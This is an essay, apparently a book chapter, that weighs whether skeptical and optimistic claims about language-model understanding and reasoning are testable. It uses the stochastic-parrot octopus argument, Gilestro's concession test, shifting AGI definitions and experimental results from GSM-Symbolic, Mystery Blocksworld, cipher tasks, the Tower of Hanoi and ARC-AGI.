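Bender had worked out the argument about meaning a year earlier with Alexander Koller, another computational linguist. They illustrated it with a story in which two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has designed for throwing coconuts, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is but gets by with vague praise. Finally, a bear attacks A. She has some sticks and asks how to defend herself, but the octopus cannot help her.

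The story illustrates a definition. Let E be the expressions of a language and I the communicative intents, meaning whatever speakers want to get across, which usually concerns something outside language. Meaning is then a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i), and to understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it. A model trained only to predict text receives many expressions and no intents, so Bender and Koller concluded that it has no way to learn the relation. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) takes them to mean that such systems lack understanding "by definition". But they also made a prediction. As Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, restates it for students, harder questions would necessarily expose how shallow the octopus's understanding is.

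It helps to write out the steps:

In this argument, to understand is to recover intents from expressions. The premise is that a system that has encountered only expressions cannot learn to do this, and the conclusion is that a model trained only on text does not understand. The prediction that the model will fail at task X follows only with a further premise, that nothing can do X without understanding.

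The bridge is an auxiliary hypothesis, so if a model does X, a skeptic can give it up and keep everything above it.

In an appendix, Bender and Koller made a claim that anyone could test. They had GPT-2 complete the sentence "Three plus five equals", got nonsense, and argued that the task was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. The claim was admirably clear, but it was proved wrong the same year by GPT-3, which OpenAI had also trained only to predict text. With some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found 17.

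The failed prediction weakens the assumption that linked the skeptics' view to the test more than it supports the optimists' view. "Three plus five equals eight" must appear on thousands of web pages, so a skeptic who thinks that models recombine what they have read had no reason to expect failure. The three-digit sums are better evidence that GPT-3 had picked up something general, but it got one in five wrong, and a person with that error rate has not quite learned to add.

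Skeptics could respond by saying that current models are no longer "pure", since developers also train them on human judgments and pictures, which was not true of GPT-3. They could also keep the definition and stop making predictions. Or they could study exactly how much can be learned about meaning from form. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) did this for idealized languages. The learner never sees what an expression refers to, but can check assertions that two expressions have the same value, such as 3 + 5 and 8. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. If values depend on context, as the value of "she" does in English, there are languages for which no algorithm can do this. So whether form is enough depends on the language. The theorem gives people specific conditions to argue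 about instead of a slogan, though it doesn't settle the matter for English, because a useful system needs to be right only most of the time.

The octopus might also do better than the story allows. Perhaps the simplest explanation of the messages on the cable is that there are islands above the water, with trees and bears, and a clever enough octopus would infer this. How far a text predictor can get in this way is an empirical question, but the story is a poor test of it. *On Degrees of Freedom* finds that the story has severe drawbacks like those of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. For example, the result depends on how suspicious A is.

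### A description or a hypothesis?

Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, an essay from May, writes that she has followed the phrase on social media since the paper appeared. People can use it as a description of how language models are built, or as a hypothesis about what the models will fail to do. If it is only a description, no performance could contradict it, and the people who announce with each new release that the parrot is dead are mistaken. Anyone may use the phrase this way, but it then gives no reason to expect one performance over another.

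Some of Bender's claims are testable. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from January 2026, Bender (2026) offered what she called "an alternative hypothesis" to the view that models reason. The system is modelling the distribution of word forms, and the people testing it mistake the result for reasoning. If so, models should do badly wherever nobody's interpretation matters, for example when a proof-checking program has to accept or reject every line, but they do not.

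The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, a student newspaper's report of a lecture, quotes her as saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives one of twenty stock replies. Taken literally, this predicts that a model will get about 25 correct answers on a hundred questions with four options each. A score above 40 would be very surprising, and models passed that mark years ago. She may instead have meant that training aims at likely text rather than truth, so a true answer is a lucky by-product. But on that reading, a model could be right 99 times in a hundred and its answers would still count as lucky. Her advice not to seek answers from a model would then need further support, presumably an error rate.

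Bender and Inie (2026) go further in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* and rule out part of the vocabulary. They write that a model does not make "mistakes" and does not actually answer questions. They worry, reasonably, that human words lead people to trust machines too much. But this rule creates a problem for skeptics too, because their best evidence comes from counting wrong answers, which is hard to do if models cannot answer questions.

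Margaret Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, defends the phrase on narrower grounds. She says it was meant for language models, not for the larger systems that companies now build around them. It refers to the fallacy of concluding that models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. She is right that this is a bad inference, but exposing a bad argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, and few optimists in 2026 argue from fluency. They point to proofs and working software. Restricting the phrase to models also excludes most of the products people now argue about, which are larger systems.

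Every inquiry needs definitions, and a skeptic who reserves "understanding" for creatures that can be held to account may have good moral or legal reasons for doing so. But the definition alone can't support a prediction. A railway timetable can't make promises, yet it may still be right every day. Someone who warns a hospital that a model will misread unusual cases because it doesn't understand medicine needs separate evidence that this lack of understanding leads to such misreadings.

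### Gilestro's tests

Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, has tried to say in general when this kind of skepticism stops responding to evidence. He is a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who studies insects, and he thinks he has seen it all before. For decades, whenever crows did something clever, doubters called it instinct, then conditioning, then a special adaptation. His most painful example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that in 1772 eighteen prominent citizens examined her to establish whether she had written them. They concluded that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". (Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the arguments and not the wrongs.) In each case the doubters admit the performance and deny that it is evidence. He proposes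 seven tests for spotting this:

1. *Falsifiability*: what evidence would change the doubter's mind?
2. *Invisible absence*: is the thing supposedly missing something that nobody could observe?
3. *Ontological precedence*: does the verdict follow from what the entity is, whatever it does?
4. *Consistency*: would the doubter apply the same standard to people?
5. *Goal-post*: did the criteria change after the entity met them?
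6. *Mechanism*: is the objection to how the entity does it, when nobody disputes that it does?
7. *Contamination*: does having learned from examples count against it?

In his view, a position is in the trap if it fails on any one of falsifiability, invisible absence or ontological precedence. Moving a goalpost, objecting to a mechanism or suspecting contamination can be proper, and becomes a symptom only when someone does it wholesale.

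He reduces the matter to one challenge, the concession test. If models keep improving as they have for five years, until they match or beat human experts on new problems of every kind, at what point would the skeptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The answer must be operational, so that someone could run the test and measure the outcome. It must be consistent, so that a person or an animal that passed would get the same credit. The skeptic must also fix it in advance and agree to change the verdict if a model passes.

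These are good conditions, and skeptics can meet them. Around 1900 a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that the horse was reading the questioner's posture. This was an objection to the mechanism, but it implied that Hans should fail whenever the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans got 89 percent right when the questioner knew the answer and 6 percent when the questioner didn't. The doubters were wrong in all of Gilestro's historical cases, so those cases can't show how often doubters are wrong.

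One weakness of the tests is that they are stricter than anything Lakatos would have asked. Newton's laws, taken alone, would fail the falsifiability test. A fair examiner should test the core claim together with the belt of auxiliary assumptions its holder has stated. Gilestro is sometimes too quick to call a claim unfalsifiable. In an experiment by Loru and colleagues, six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 percent of the time, while people who weren't experts did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the models rely on word associations instead of contextual reasoning. Gilestro marks this conclusion as unfalsifiable, but one could test it by attaching a respected newspaper's name to a shoddy article and seeing whether the rating follows the name or the article.

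The larger worry is that Gilestro's definition of intelligence may settle the dispute in the optimists' favour before it starts. He defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. He admits that if one defines intelligence functionally, a system with all the functional markers "is, by that definition, intelligent". This seems similar to the fault he finds with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence. In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that intelligence requires processing meanings, that language models process only form, and that they therefore lack intelligence. Gilestro objects that Floridi has never said what observation would show that a model processes meanings.

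The two arguments differ in that Gilestro's needs a second premise, that the systems achieve goals flexibly in new situations, which could turn out to be false. A model that did well on familiar problems but failed on unfamiliar ones would not be intelligent by his definition. The definition therefore determines what kind of evidence counts, but not whether a given system is intelligent. It suits questions about accuracy and robustness, but it leaves out the logical process that Højer requires and the meaning that Bender requires, so it doesn't settle their question. Gilestro would reply that they should say what else they require and what would show it, which seems fair. He also grants that skeptics who ask for grounding, or for the ability to recognize and correct a breach of the norms of language, are doing science as long as they say what evidence would change their minds.

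He puts the point about hidden ingredients in Bayesian terms. Let E be some essence that real intelligence has and imitation lacks, and let D be everything anyone can observe, inside the system or out. If

P(D | E) = P(D | not E),

the data can't shift the odds on E, and a skeptic who believes that E is missing will end where they began. The same equation catches some optimists. Suppose E is a latent ability to reason which is present even when the model fails, because nobody has yet found the right way to bring it out. If that ability would leave no trace by which anyone could tell it from plain inability, then it is exactly as empty as the missing essence.

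Gilestro applies his seven tests to nine positions, all held by doubters. An even-handed analysis would apply the concession test to optimists too. Suppose scores keep rising for five years on problems like those in the training data but stay flat on problems unlike them. At what point would an optimist concede that the models were matching patterns after all?

### Optimism without a date

No run of failures can refute an optimist who gives no date, whereas one success refutes a skeptic who says that models will never do some particular task. Skeptics who name a task therefore take the greater risk and deserve credit for it, provided they accept the loss when it comes. Once both sides agree on a date, the difference disappears. (The record of dated forecasts, on both sides, is a matter for its own section.)

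A predicted date is hard to test if it is unclear what is supposed to happen by then. Optimists usually call their goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they have never agreed on what it is. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is a demanding standard, and testing it would require a list of the work that counts. According to a 2024 report in The Information, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, which an accountant could verify but which has little to do with reasoning. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that sorts systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform (50%, 90% or 99%) and by whether they do so on one task or many. In February 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence,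 using a definition that requires neither a body nor autonomy. Amodei has dismissed the term AGI as marketing.

Bender makes a similar complaint about the term "artificial intelligence" in her encyclopedia article, tracing it to a 1955 grant proposal that needed one name for several unrelated projects. She declines to define it and warns that people who discuss it without a working definition "risk incoherence". The same warning applies to AGI. A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2030 without choosing among these definitions can probably claim success then under one of them.

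Milestones have the same problem. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls that the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by" and that daily life carried on. There is evidence that models can pass the test. Gilestro cites one experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time, and a later one in which GPT-4.5, suitably prompted, did better than chance in Turing's original three-way game. He complains that people who had valued the test then decided that it measured only fluency or deception. No doubt some did, but many philosophers had rejected the test decades earlier, and they can't be accused of abandoning a standard they never accepted. Optimists who treated the test as a great threshold also have to explain why less followed from passing it than they expected.

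The reply "The next model will fix it" has often been right. For example, it would have been right within months about GPT-2's failure to add three and five. The prediction is testable if the speaker names the model, the task and the score, and concedes something if that model fails too.

Blaming the prompt is harder to judge. Wording does affect results, and the chain of thought began as a discovery about wording. But someone who may keep rewording a question until the model gets it right can make anything look capable. Consider a program that guesses at random among four options. If it gets ten tries at a question, one for each wording, and the tester keeps the best, the chance of a correct answer is

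1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.94.

Skeptics can do the same in reverse, by rewording a question until the model fails. If a model answers correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it fails at least one of twenty rewordings is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, so publishing only the failure shows very little. Both sides can avoid this problem by choosing the wording on one set of questions and scoring the model on another.

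### Is research on AGI degenerating?

A critic could use the changing definitions of AGI to make a Lakatosian case against the optimists. Before 2020, the argument goes, AGI meant general human-level ability, and the Turing test was the benchmark. When chatbots could pass informal versions of the test but still couldn't plan, researchers switched to scales of capability. When models did well on tests but companies struggled to get any use out of them, developers began to talk about economic value. In 2026 some declared that AGI had arrived. The critic would conclude that the programme is degenerating, because each change followed an embarrassment, lowered the standard, and predicted nothing.

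The chronology is shaky because OpenAI published its economic definition in 2018, well before the embarrassment that supposedly prompted it. The definitions also come from two rival laboratories and four academics who use the same word differently, so they are not a series of theories in Lakatos's sense. And the standards have risen at least once, with the 2025 release of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be harder than the set before it.

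Those puzzles, which once looked like the strongest part of the case, are now weak evidence for it. Leading models at first solved only a few percent of them, which seemed to confirm that imitation levels off short of real generalization, but by December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 50 percent. The high failure rate of corporate AI projects is also weak evidence, because many fail when managers misunderstand what the system is for, and an optimist would expect that even of a system that reasons perfectly well. Finally, the skeptics discount the real surprises of the early 2020s, such as models learning new tasks from their prompts, as "within-distribution", meaning close to the training data. Unless someone defined the boundary of the distribution beforehand, this time the skeptics are repairing their position after the fact.

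The case is partly right, because someone who announces that AGI is already here, using a definition that existing systems satisfy, has predicted nothing. But a vague term makes individual claims untestable, which is a different fault from degeneration. Optimists can also state their core position without using the term.

### Jagged ability

Models are often much better at one task than at another that looks easier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still be unable to tell the time reliably. Researchers call this jagged intelligence. Most of this unevenness is surely real, but some may come from faults in the tests. The report cites a review that found invalid questions in many popular benchmarks, from 2 percent in one to 42 percent in GSM8K, a collection of schoolbook problems much like the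 one about the baker.

Calling a model's abilities "jagged" doesn't explain them, and optimists and skeptics can both use the word. To an optimist, a gold medal shows what the models can do, and their trouble reading clocks will be fixed. A skeptic thinks the trouble with clocks reveals the models' real limits and attributes the medal to a great many practice problems. If the models had read clocks perfectly but won no medal, both could have told the same stories with the examples swapped. A claim of jaggedness starts to be testable only if the people making it predict where the models will do well and where they will do badly.

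OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, shows how one might begin. The company estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help, and broke the estimates down. Between 1 August and 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the second figure for the magazine TechRadar as a stumble, which is fair enough, although a year earlier it might have been news that agents could do a quarter of such work at all. OpenAI also sorted tasks by how long they would take a person:

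| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An optimist can use figures like these to make a forecast that could fail. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the share of tasks completed. Over seven months, the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 for the shorter tasks, a factor of about 2.9, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for the longer ones, a factor of about 3.6. If they grow by the same factors again, the agents will complete about 71 percent of the shorter tasks and 66 percent of the longer ones in May 2027. A skeptic who thinks the agents have already mastered the familiar part of the work should expect much lower percentages and can specify them in advance.

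OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise in the success rate can't be attributed to improved ability alone. If people learn which jobs an agent is good at and stop giving it the others, its success rate rises even if the agent hasn't changed. A proper test would use a fixed set of tasks. It could also compare the two explanations of jaggedness. Before anyone knows the success rates, outsiders could rate twenty kinds of task for how much similar material is publicly available, and separately for how long they take and how easily a program can check the result. Skeptics should expect the ratings for public material to predict the success rates better, while optimists should expect the ratings for length and ease of checking to predict them better.

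*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organization METR, offers another model for optimists to copy. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with 50 percent reliability, and it found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. If the trend holds, the length after t months is

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/7).

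The formula tolerates bad measurement. If the true lengths were a tenth of the measured ones, every milestone would arrive log₂10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, late. That is why METR could forecast that agents would do a large share of week-long software tasks in under a decade without being sure of its own scale. The formula is still falsifiable, because the length should increase roughly elevenfold in two years, and no growth over that period would contradict it. In practice, though, testing it is becoming more difficult. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An optimist's position can become untestable simply because nobody can measure the task lengths it predicts.

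### Rewording the claims

Most of the untestable claims on both sides have a similar version that can be tested. The numbers and dates below are examples. Whoever holds the claim should choose their own before anyone runs the test, and should choose ones that the other side would bet against.

| Side | Untestable wording | Testable rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | "It only imitates reasoning." | On 200 new problems of equal difficulty for people, the model will score at least 20 points lower on those whose method of solution has no published worked example. |
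| Skeptic | "It must have been in the training data." | The model will score at least 15 points higher on problems published before its training ended than on equally hard problems written afterwards. |
| Skeptic | "It doesn't really understand." | Through 2027, any model trained only on text will do worse than the median adult on 200 new questions about what happens when someone pushes, stacks or ties together ordinary objects. |
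| Optimist | "AGI is coming." | By the end of 2028, one system will match the median professional on at least 90 percent of 500 tasks that an outside panel lists, and keeps secret, in 2026. |
| Optimist | "You prompted it badly." | After one day with 50 practice questions, a skilled user will find a prompt that raises the model's score from 40 to at least 70 percent on 200 separate questions. |
| Optimist | "Its abilities are just jagged." | On a fixed set of research tasks, the gap between the agents' best and worst kinds of task will shrink from 54 points to under 30 by the end of 2027, with no fall in the best. |

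## Do models fail in the ways that pattern matching predicts?

Skeptics have already made many predictions like the ones in that table. They take a task that models do well, change something that shouldn't matter to a system that reasons, and predict that accuracy will fall. The pattern-matcher position is most scientific when it makes these predictions, because they would fail if the models kept getting the answers right. But people also do worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks. A drop in accuracy therefore favours skeptics only if it is larger than an optimist should expect, or if it depends on a feature of the training text that a reasoner would ignore.

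### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

The best-known of these experiments starts from GSM8K, the collection of schoolbook problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. A model that works out its answers should score about as well on the new questions as on the originals, while one that partly remembers the originals should do better on those. The researchers, most of them at Apple, also made a set with two extra clauses that lengthen the calculation, and another with an extra clause that looks relevant but changes nothing. These are some of the scores, in percent:

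| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers made less difference than the result's fame suggests. A score of 88 on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3.2 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's fall of 5.9 points is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96 for statistical significance. Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised this kind of objection, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. They also point out that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions. But all 25 answered the same 100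 originals, and if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would have benefited.

Lengthening the problems is also a weak test, because anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them in a longer calculation. Surprisingly, o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, had a score in that column that did not fall at all.

The skeptics' best evidence is that models' scores drop sharply when a question includes an irrelevant clause. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the small ones and answered 185. A skeptic can easily explain this, since nearly every number in a schoolbook problem has a use, and a system that copies the usual steps will use the five too. An optimist had no reason to expect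 such large drops. Most of the scores did not recover even when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers.

Children also use irrelevant numbers in word problems. Around 1980, French researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six calculated an age. They had learned the same convention about schoolbook problems, and few people would conclude that they couldn't reason. *GSM-Symbolic* gives no human scores, so it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the convention and how much from an inability to reason. The paper attributes the drop to deep problems that examples and further training would not easily fix. Yet in its own table, accuracy falls by about 32 points for GPT-4o and 15 for o1-preview, so training a model to write long chains of thought seems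 to have removed about half of the effect.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

A more thorough test is to change the rules of the task. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 45 is 72. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8, 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, so the answer is 73. You still add columns and carry, but most sums on the internet are in base 10.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks on this plan. They asked GPT-4 and three other models to trace programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and to find guitar chords after someone has retuned a string. They also set out beforehand what each view implied. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well under both sets of rules, while one with a procedure tied to the usual rules should do worse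 under the new ones. To make sure that the models had understood the instructions, the researchers added easy checks, such as asking which number comes after 18 in base 9. (It is 20.)

Accuracy fell consistently and substantially, but on most tasks it stayed above chance. The results contradict both the view that models only repeat what they have read, which predicts scores near chance, and the view that they had learned arithmetic in general, which predicts almost no drop. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill and also relied on narrow habits. A person raised on base 10 also has both, but can usually get base 9 right by going slowly.

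Kambhampati's group ran a purer version of the test, changing only the words and not the rules. Their benchmark, PlanBench, includes Blocksworld, an old exercise in which a robot hand restacks blocks into a required order. Mystery Blocksworld contains logically identical problems, but picking up a block is called "attack", and a block resting on another is described as an object that "craves" another. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well because it uses only the stated rules. If models plan by retrieving similar plans, they should do much worse on the renamed version.

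Renaming lowered scores sharply in results that the group published in September 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the ordinary models, solved 62.6 percent of the plain problems and 0.8 percent of the renamed ones. In the same paper, o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems and 52.8 percent of the renamed ones. Its score dropped further, to 37.3 percent, when random strings of letters replaced words like "attack", which suggests that the misleading meanings of those words didn't cause the drop. It also solved only about 24 percent of plain problems that needed 20 to 40 steps.

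The prediction about renaming was risky, and the results strongly confirmed it for one generation of models but only partly for the next. By November 2025, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues had found that GPT-5 could match LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on standard planning tasks. Renaming still lowered GPT-5's score, but less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models.

In 2024 Kambhampati's group followed OpenAI in treating o1 as a new kind of model, so its successes did not count against their claim that language models can't plan. In 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models are just language models with more specific training and that "there is no extra magic". If so, language models went from solving almost none of the renamed problems to solving half of them, and the earlier claim was too strong.

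CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning”* (2026) describes a similar weakness in how models read computer programs. Aditya Thimmaiah and colleagues redefined familiar symbols so that, for instance, "+" and "−" swapped meanings. In a second version they replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly appears in any training text. The models were given the new rules and had to work out what each program would do. Only one of the 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was reliable, and it too failed when the programs had nested loops and complicated branching. This is close to what Wu and colleagues would have predicted. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

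### The pull of probable text

All of these experiments change the task and look for a drop in accuracy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) went further by deriving three predictions about what should be hard for a system trained to predict internet text. Accuracy should be higher when the task is common in the training text, when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, and, to a smaller degree, when the question is a probable piece of text. This should hold even for mechanical tasks in which probability is irrelevant.

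Simple ciphers make a good test. Decoding a message means moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Moving by 13 places is over a hundred times as common online as moving by 12, and no harder. Given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in both ciphers, GPT-4 decoded the first correctly but turned the second into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Across many messages, it decoded 51 percent correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words. When it reversed lists of words, it got 97 percent right when the answer was probable and 53 percent when it was improbable. GPT-4 could also multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it went wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

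An optimist who thought that GPT-4 had learned to shift letters should have expected the sense of the message to make no difference. The prediction was therefore risky. It was also new in Worrall's sense, because it came from the training method, with nothing adjusted to fit the scores. (Other researchers had already found in 2022 that models did better on sums with common numbers, so it was not a complete surprise.)

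There is a simple way to see why the effect should occur. Suppose that a model works out the letters imperfectly, and that its evidence favours the right sentence over some plausible wrong one by 100 to 1. By Bayes' rule,

odds after decoding = strength of evidence × odds before decoding.

If the two sentences are equally common in ordinary text, the model should favour the right one by 100 to 1. If the right one is a thousand times rarer than the wrong one, the odds fall to 1 to 10 and the model will usually be wrong. If the model then decodes more carefully, so that its evidence favours the right sentence by a million to one, the overall odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of that sentence and the effect seems to disappear. It returns if the right sentence is a million times rarer or the cipher is harder.

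A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* and found much the same thing. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. For example, when the words to be sorted all began with "i", the model did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also sometimes used more tokens on the rare version of a task even when accuracy was nearly equal. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent, but the second letters took far more tokens.

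McCoy and colleagues thought this supported their approach, since o1's training rewards reasoning but presumably also includes text prediction. That is fair, though they took less of a risk than they had the first time, because they began the second paper by saying that the effect might or might not survive. A person deciphering a smudged letter also guesses the words that make sense. Sensitivity to probability shows that statistics influence the answer, but it doesn't rule out some reasoning as well.

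The reversal curse is a related failure. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. When asked about real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. These results surprised people who thought that models stored facts as people do. A skeptic can explain them easily, because learning to predict B after A gives a network no practice in predicting A after B.

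The failure to reverse a learned fact is weaker evidence about reasoning. Models easily reverse the same sentence when it is in the prompt, so they can make the inference, and the failure lies in how training stores facts. People have a similar difficulty when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

### Where long puzzles break down

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023, but the same short procedure solves every case. An optimist might expect a model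 that has learned the procedure to keep applying it, while a skeptic should expect the model to fail once the puzzle has more disks than the worked examples on the web.

The models' accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell to zero as the puzzles grew, reaching zero by about ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Telling them how to solve the puzzles did not help.

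The best-known reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author. He noticed that one of the other puzzles, in which a boat ferries pairs of people across a river, has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three. Apple's researchers had counted the models' answers to these unsolvable versions as failures. He also argued that the models had reached their output limit. At roughly ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191). When he instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models succeeded with 15 disks.

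Lawsen was right about the boat puzzles. The output limit explains the failures at 13 disks and above, but not a collapse at ten. And the program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so a skeptic would expect a pattern matcher to write it well.

A better objection is that a sudden collapse doesn't distinguish the two positions. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended Apple's method to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They expected a real reasoner to get worse gradually and a pattern matcher to collapse abruptly. They reported abrupt collapses, with accuracy often falling by more than 50 percent past a certain size. But they also give a formula for the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi when each move is right with probability p:

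P(success) ≈ p^(2ⁿ − 1).

A system that knows the Tower of Hanoi procedure perfectly but averages one slip per thousand moves will solve 88 percent of puzzles with seven disks, 36 percent with ten and under 2 percent with twelve. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a very reliable reasoner's success rate drops sharply as disks are added.

The formula doesn't explain some of Apple's findings, especially the difference between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fewer than five in the river puzzle, whose longer versions are rarer on the web. A skeptic should have expected this. An optimist can correctly reply that the river puzzle requires more searching at each step, and the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

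Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed an oddity in how developers had trained the older models, and said the problem is absent from GPT-5.5 onwards. This is a good kind of claim for an optimist to make, because he named the model and anyone with access to it can run the puzzles, but he gave no scores. Utsho and colleagues do not contradict him, because all six of their models are older than GPT-5.5. Kambhampati answers that each model has an "inference horizon", set by the length of the step-by-step solutions in its training, and that newer models have longer horizons. If he is right, GPT-5.5 should still break down when solutions get long enough, and it should break down at shorter lengths on puzzles with few published solutions, even where each move is equally easy.

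### Puzzles designed to defeat memorization

In 2019 François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because enough practice can produce it. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He illustrated this definition with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, each with its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. The rules use ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet expected systems that mainly memorize to do badly however large they grew.

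Chollet was right for five years. GPT-3 scored zero on his puzzles, and in 2024 GPT-4o scored about 5 percent despite a vastly larger investment. Then in December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which helped it with the format, but the test puzzles were secret. Chollet said at once that this was a real advance and that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before.

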